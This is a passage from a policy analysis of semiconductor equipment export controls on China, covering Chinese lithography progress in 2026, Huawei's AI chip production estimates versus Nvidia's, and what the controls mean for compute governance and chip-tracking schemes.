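A localization rate measures Chinese toolmakers' share of the Chinese market, which can change separately from their share of the world market. In 2023 they had 9.6 percent of the Chinese market and 3.2 percent of the world market, according to Allen. If they sold almost everything at home, China must have bought about a third of the world's equipment. Their world share is then roughly the localization rate multiplied by China's share of world purchases, so it rises when Chinese fabs buy more, even if no fab switches supplier.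 Chinese fabs bought much more in these years, and this boom probably explains part of the growth that CSET found, but it can't explain a sevenfold rise in planarization in one year.

Localization rates will soon be weaker evidence of what the controls have done, because Chinese officials have begun to demand higher rates. Triolo reports that since late 2025 officials have informally told fabs that at least 50 percent of the tools they use to add capacity should be domestic. Officials typically reject proposals below that level, but they are more flexible about advanced production, where suitable Chinese tools may be scarce.

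Chinese toolmakers have kept growing since CSET's data end. AMEC had installed about 5,000 etching chambers by the end of 2024. China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) reports that it had more than 8,800 chambers on over 220 production lines by June 2026, although this figure may also include other kinds of tool.

### Lithography in 2026

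News about Chinese lithography often treats three different achievements as the same. A prototype shows that a design can work, at least in part. A delivered machine has reached a fab, which still has to test it. A machine proven in volume production prints thousands of wafers at a good yield without frequent breakdowns.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a state-backed Chinese effort involving Huawei had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The team reportedly included former ASML engineers and reused parts from older ASML machines. Triolo thinks it highly likely that the team has generated some EUV light, but the industry observers he consulted had seen no independent proof. Sceptics add that there is no public evidence of a stable light source or a complete optical system. China would also need machines to write the patterned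 masks that an EUV scanner uses, and no Chinese firm is publicly known to have one proven at the leading edge.

Reuters suggested that the machine would not be ready for production before 2030, while Triolo thinks it could be sooner. It had made no chips as of August 2026 (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* puts China where ASML was in 2004. ASML took roughly 15 more years to make EUV fit for mass production, though a follower that can hire ASML's former engineers may need less time.

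In 2025, SMIC began testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a startup affiliated with the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, was leading a new production effort. The Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), cites plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. By comparison, ASML expects to ship 130 immersion systems in 2026 and to expand capacity by 30 percent the next year, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article by ChinaTechNews.com staff.

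Sources disagree about how many machines exist. Reuters expected deliveries later in 2026, but the next day DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026), the Financial Times reported in September a target of 12 machines by the end of the year and attributed the machines to Yuliangsheng.

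No report describes a Chinese immersion machine proven in volume production. SMIC and Huawei are testing theirs on simpler chips, and SMIC still relies on ASML. JP Morgan analysts warned in July that a handful of machines is a long way from high-volume manufacturing, which depends on yield, speed, reliability and accurately aligning each layer with the last.

In February Triolo expected China to be mass-producing immersion machines by mid-to-late 2027, which was about a year too cautious if Aishengna's first few machines count as mass production. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* treats those machines as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that in June had expected machines on a commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. But that forecast could still prove right, because five unproven machines a year are not a commercial scale. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named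 as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gives 2038 as the date for a viable domestic scanner capable of 7-nanometre production. The machines are late by China's own schedule, since the 2015 roadmap called for them before 2025.

In November 2026 SMEE claimed that more than 90 percent of the key components in its front-end systems, which make chips rather than package them, are domestic. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) adds that the equipment is moving into volume production. Such percentages depend on what a company counts as a component, and the last 10 percent may include the hardest parts. A scanner with a German lens, for example, depends on Germany even if everything else in it is Chinese. More generally, Wentz and Lin argue in CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* that Chinese firms and local governments exaggerate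 their progress because good news brings them recognition and funding from Beijing.

### The five accelerants since 2021

Hunt, Khan and Peterson expected imported components to save Chinese toolmakers years of work until China had its own suppliers. The immersion programme supports this expectation. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers slowed production in 2026, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026). Yuliangsheng reportedly uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses may have come from the second-hand market. Huawei's investment arm is backing Chinese makers of lenses and light sources to fill these gaps. Allied governments still let Chinese toolmakers buy many components, so nobody has yet fully tested the report's proposal to cut off the supply.

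The report predicted that toolmakers would get more subsidies than they could use well. The state has since become even more generous. The third phase of its main chip fund, the Big Fund, has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), and a venture fund launched in late 2025 is meant to mobilise up to 1 trillion yuan ($144 billion) for chips, AI and other technologies. But Triolo says the Big Fund has paid out its new money slowly because officials remain cautious after corruption scandals. Allen thinks it plausible that by 2022 the industry could hardly have used more investment productively. Both observations support the report's view that money was not what toolmakers lacked most.

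Chinese firms have continued to acquire explicit knowledge in the ways the report described. Allen cites a Dutch newspaper's account of an employee who stole chipmaking equipment secrets and now works for Huawei, and Reuters described the EUV effort as partly reverse engineering. The ban on EUV exports seems to have made reverse engineering harder. Triolo notes that the team had no spare EUV machines to take apart, and the parts easiest to reuse from older scanners, such as those that move and position wafers, don't include the EUV optics. This is the best evidence for the report's advice to concentrate on machines China had not yet acquired.

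The report also predicted that even a few returning engineers could help a Chinese firm a lot. If Reuters is right about the EUV team, that was a good prediction. Triolo thinks former ASML engineers help most with getting the light source, optics and moving parts to work together steadily, which is typical of work that relies on tacit know-how. The American ban on supporting advanced Chinese fabs does little to stop such recruitment because it doesn't cover most foreign engineers.

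Collaboration with fabs has changed the most. In 2021 Chinese toolmakers had trouble finding fabs that would test their machines. Now AMEC and Naura have replaced American suppliers at YMTC, CXMT and SMIC, and SMIC is even testing an unproven Chinese scanner. The controls the report recommended probably encouraged this. The jump in planarization is hard to explain without them, although the 50 percent guidance has since given fabs another reason to buy Chinese machines.

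It is impossible to know how much the controls sped up Chinese toolmakers overall, because no one can observe how the industry would have developed if China had had the same targets, subsidies and chip boom but could buy any foreign machine. Without the controls, Chinese fabs might have gone on neglecting domestic tools, as Triolo believes, or toolmakers might have learned faster from foreign partners and components, as Tesla's suppliers did. It is also hard to tell whether the controls led to the founding of Aishengna. Its state-owned shareholders founded it in August 2023, ten months after the American rules, but the government had been asking for the machine it makes since 2015.

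## What equipment controls mean for AI computing power

Training and running powerful AI systems takes large numbers of advanced chips. Compute governance means trying to influence who can build such systems by controlling access to those chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons for focusing on computing power instead of data or algorithms. Governments can detect it, because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity. They can restrict access to it, for example through export controls. They can also measure it, and the amount of computation gives a rough idea of what a model can do.

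Compute governance is not the subject of the 2021 report, whose summary mentions AI as one of several uses of advanced chips and proposes no scheme for governing it. Later writers connected equipment controls to AI governance. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists restrictions on chipmaking equipment among the ways to limit AI, because they act at an earlier stage than monitoring data centres.

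The United States also bans the sale of its best AI chips to China. Chinese companies have two main ways around the ban, which are to smuggle the chips in or make them in China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly sent servers to China and then showed inspectors dummies with copied serial-number stickers. Equipment controls can't stop such smuggling, but they do affect chip production in China, which becomes more important as smuggling gets harder.

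### From lithography machines to chips

Fedasiuk and Torres estimate how many chips China could print with the immersion machines it bought in one year. ASML shipped 129 in 2024. If Chinese buyers took 70 percent, they got about 90. Most of these machines can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, so one running nonstop would make 2.4 million passes a year, where a pass is one exposure of a whole wafer. Ninety machines would make about 216 million.

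But a 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and with multi-patterning a fab has to carry out about a dozen of them two to four times each. If immersion machines handled every step, a wafer would need roughly 92 to 116 passes, and 216 million passes would be enough for about 2 million wafers. Fedasiuk and Torres say "several million", which is possible if simpler machines print the less demanding layers.

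Real machines stop for maintenance and repairs. If they achieve half their theoretical maximum, they would process about 1 million wafers a year. Each wafer has room for roughly 80 dies (single pieces of silicon) of the size used in Huawei's 910C AI chip. Fedasiuk and Torres cite yields as low as 20 percent for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. At that yield, 16 of the 80 dies would work, so a million wafers would provide 16 million good dies. Each 910C needs two, so this would be enough for 8 million chips a year.

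No one thinks China makes close to that many. Many of the 90 machines went to fabs that make older chips, and a production line also needs enough of every other tool. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, from September 2025, conservatively estimated that SMIC would have a total capacity of 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026. Fedasiuk and Torres's main conclusion, that China can print the 1.6 million dies Huawei wants in 2026, is more modest and holds up well. Even with 16 good dies per wafer, that would take about 100,000 wafers a year, or roughly 14 percent of the capacity SemiAnalysis expected.

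A similar calculation in *Innovation under Pressure* needs correcting. Following the analyst TP Huang, Triolo multiplies 100,000 wafers by 30 good dies each and gets an upper bound of 3 million AI chips a year for China. But the surrounding capacity figures are monthly. At 100,000 wafers a month, fabs would produce 36 million good dies a year, enough for 18 million two-die chips. The 3 million figure is reasonable only if AI chips get about a twelfth of that capacity, and it counts dies, so it would mean 1.5 million two-die chips.

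Press reports also mix up dies and chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for its whole Ascend line of AI chips. Each 910C contains two dies, so the 910Cs would use 1.2 million of that total.

### China's output in 2026

The most detailed estimate comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which in 2026 modelled Huawei's production according to the memory available for each chip. Its median estimate is 1.5 million chips for the year, in line with what Huawei itself reportedly expects to ship:

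| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |

Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, will make about 5.9 million chips in the same year, four times as many as Huawei. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

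IAPS gives a lower estimate, expecting China's domestic production of AI chips in 2026 to be 1 to 2 percent of what American companies produce. Fedasiuk and Torres give the same range for China's capacity relative to the US-led industry. The estimates are consistent if chips with foreign memory are excluded. The 990,000 Huawei chips in the table with Chinese or probably Chinese memory have the computing power of about 500,000 H100s, or roughly 2 percent of Nvidia's output. Including other American designers would lower that share, while including other Chinese designers would raise it, though probably not by much. Cambricon, a Chinese rival to Huawei, depends on the same scarce foundry capacity and memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

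A shortage of memory explains much of the gap between the number of AI chips Chinese fabs could make logic dies for and the number Huawei can sell. The logic dies do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply the data. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Chinese replacements are late. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

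Yield and packaging also limit production. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* says SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC on comparable processes. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with three at TSMC. At that pace, chips from a wafer SMIC starts in June aren't finished until the next year. Huawei has made the logic dies in the 950 much smaller than those in the 910C, probably because a small die is less likely to contain a defect. SMIC must also make Huawei's phone processors, and according to Triolo it has promised some capacity to other Chinese AI chip designers.

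Earlier production figures are a poor measure of what SMIC can make. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* relays SemiAnalysis's projection of 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025, but Huawei was using 2.9 million TSMC-made dies it had obtained despite the export controls. Because that stock is running out, production in 2026 will be the first good measure of how many AI chips China can make for itself.

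Huawei plans to release its next two AI chips in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI still expects Nvidia's lead in arithmetic speed per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. Equipment controls are part of the reason, because without EUV machines SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips.

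Huawei hopes to get around this limit by stacking logic dies. It is starting with its phone chips in 2026 and plans to extend the method to its AI chips in 2030. Export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the dies together. Besi, the leading maker of one type, earned about 27 percent of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Stacking two large AI dies will still be difficult, because one bad die ruins the pair and the heat is hard to remove. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI projects that Huawei will make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, at most 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

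### A lasting lead or a separate supply chain

Supporters of equipment controls want to preserve this lead. IAPS calls access to equipment the key variable that could let China catch up in AI. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping the chip controls as well, because China falls short in both the quality and the number of its chips. If Huawei can't meet Chinese demand, American chips would add to China's computing power instead of just replacing Huawei's chips.

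Some researchers who worry about AI itself see another benefit. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes how governments could restrain AI development if they decided it had become too dangerous. They would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. Tracking is feasible because so few factories make these chips, fewer than 20 according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Barnett warns that it would become much harder if production spread. Equipment controls help prevent that spread by limiting who can equip an advanced fab.

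Critics think the controls will eventually destroy the leverage they depend on. Triolo argues that the chokepoint strategy has already failed, because China has responded by building its own supply chain. Once that chain can produce good AI chips in quantity, a ban on selling American ones will matter much less. Ansari, who favours developing chip-based governance, says that such governance depends on concentrated manufacturing, which China is investing heavily to end. He cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up the rival's innovation, while very lax ones let it keep evading them.

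Verification methods that rely on American chips would also not cover China. One such method has a trusted server send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The US government could make this check a condition of exporting Nvidia's chips, but it cannot require it for chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes.

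Supporters can reply that this separate supply chain is still far from complete. Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, and relies partly on foreign memory to do so, which makes it hard to call the strategy a failure. China also set out to replace foreign equipment years before the main controls, so lifting them might not keep China dependent on foreign suppliers. Selling China more chips would not necessarily make those chips easy to monitor, either. Ansari notes that countries which import chips are likely to resist features that let a foreign government disable them, and such features would give Chinese buyers another reason to choose Huawei.

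The critics have a stronger argument about absolute numbers. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips. Huawei's 2026 production is equivalent to several times that, though much of it will go to other uses. A small share of the world's computing power could therefore be enough to train a dangerous model, and Barnett himself warns that enough untracked chips could defeat a system of restraint. Equipment controls do more to keep the United States ahead than to keep China from building powerful AI. They may still limit how many such projects China can run at once, and its existing chips will quickly become less competitive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading systems was doubling every nine months.

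Barnett's plan would need China's consent in any case, because it involves international inspection of data centres and chip production. China's advanced fabs are few and hard to hide, so an agreement could cover them even if they used only Chinese machines. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis suggest that satellite images and electricity use could confirm that a fab had shut down. But the less China needs foreign equipment and chips, the less other governments can offer it in return for accepting inspections.

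Much therefore depends on how long the controls hold China back. Ansari cites an estimate that the more ambitious safeguards built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had begun when he wrote in April 2026, the safeguards would come into wide use sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Epoch AI expects China to have its own advanced lithography machines some time after 2030, so Chinese companies may no longer need foreign chips by the time the safeguards are widespread.
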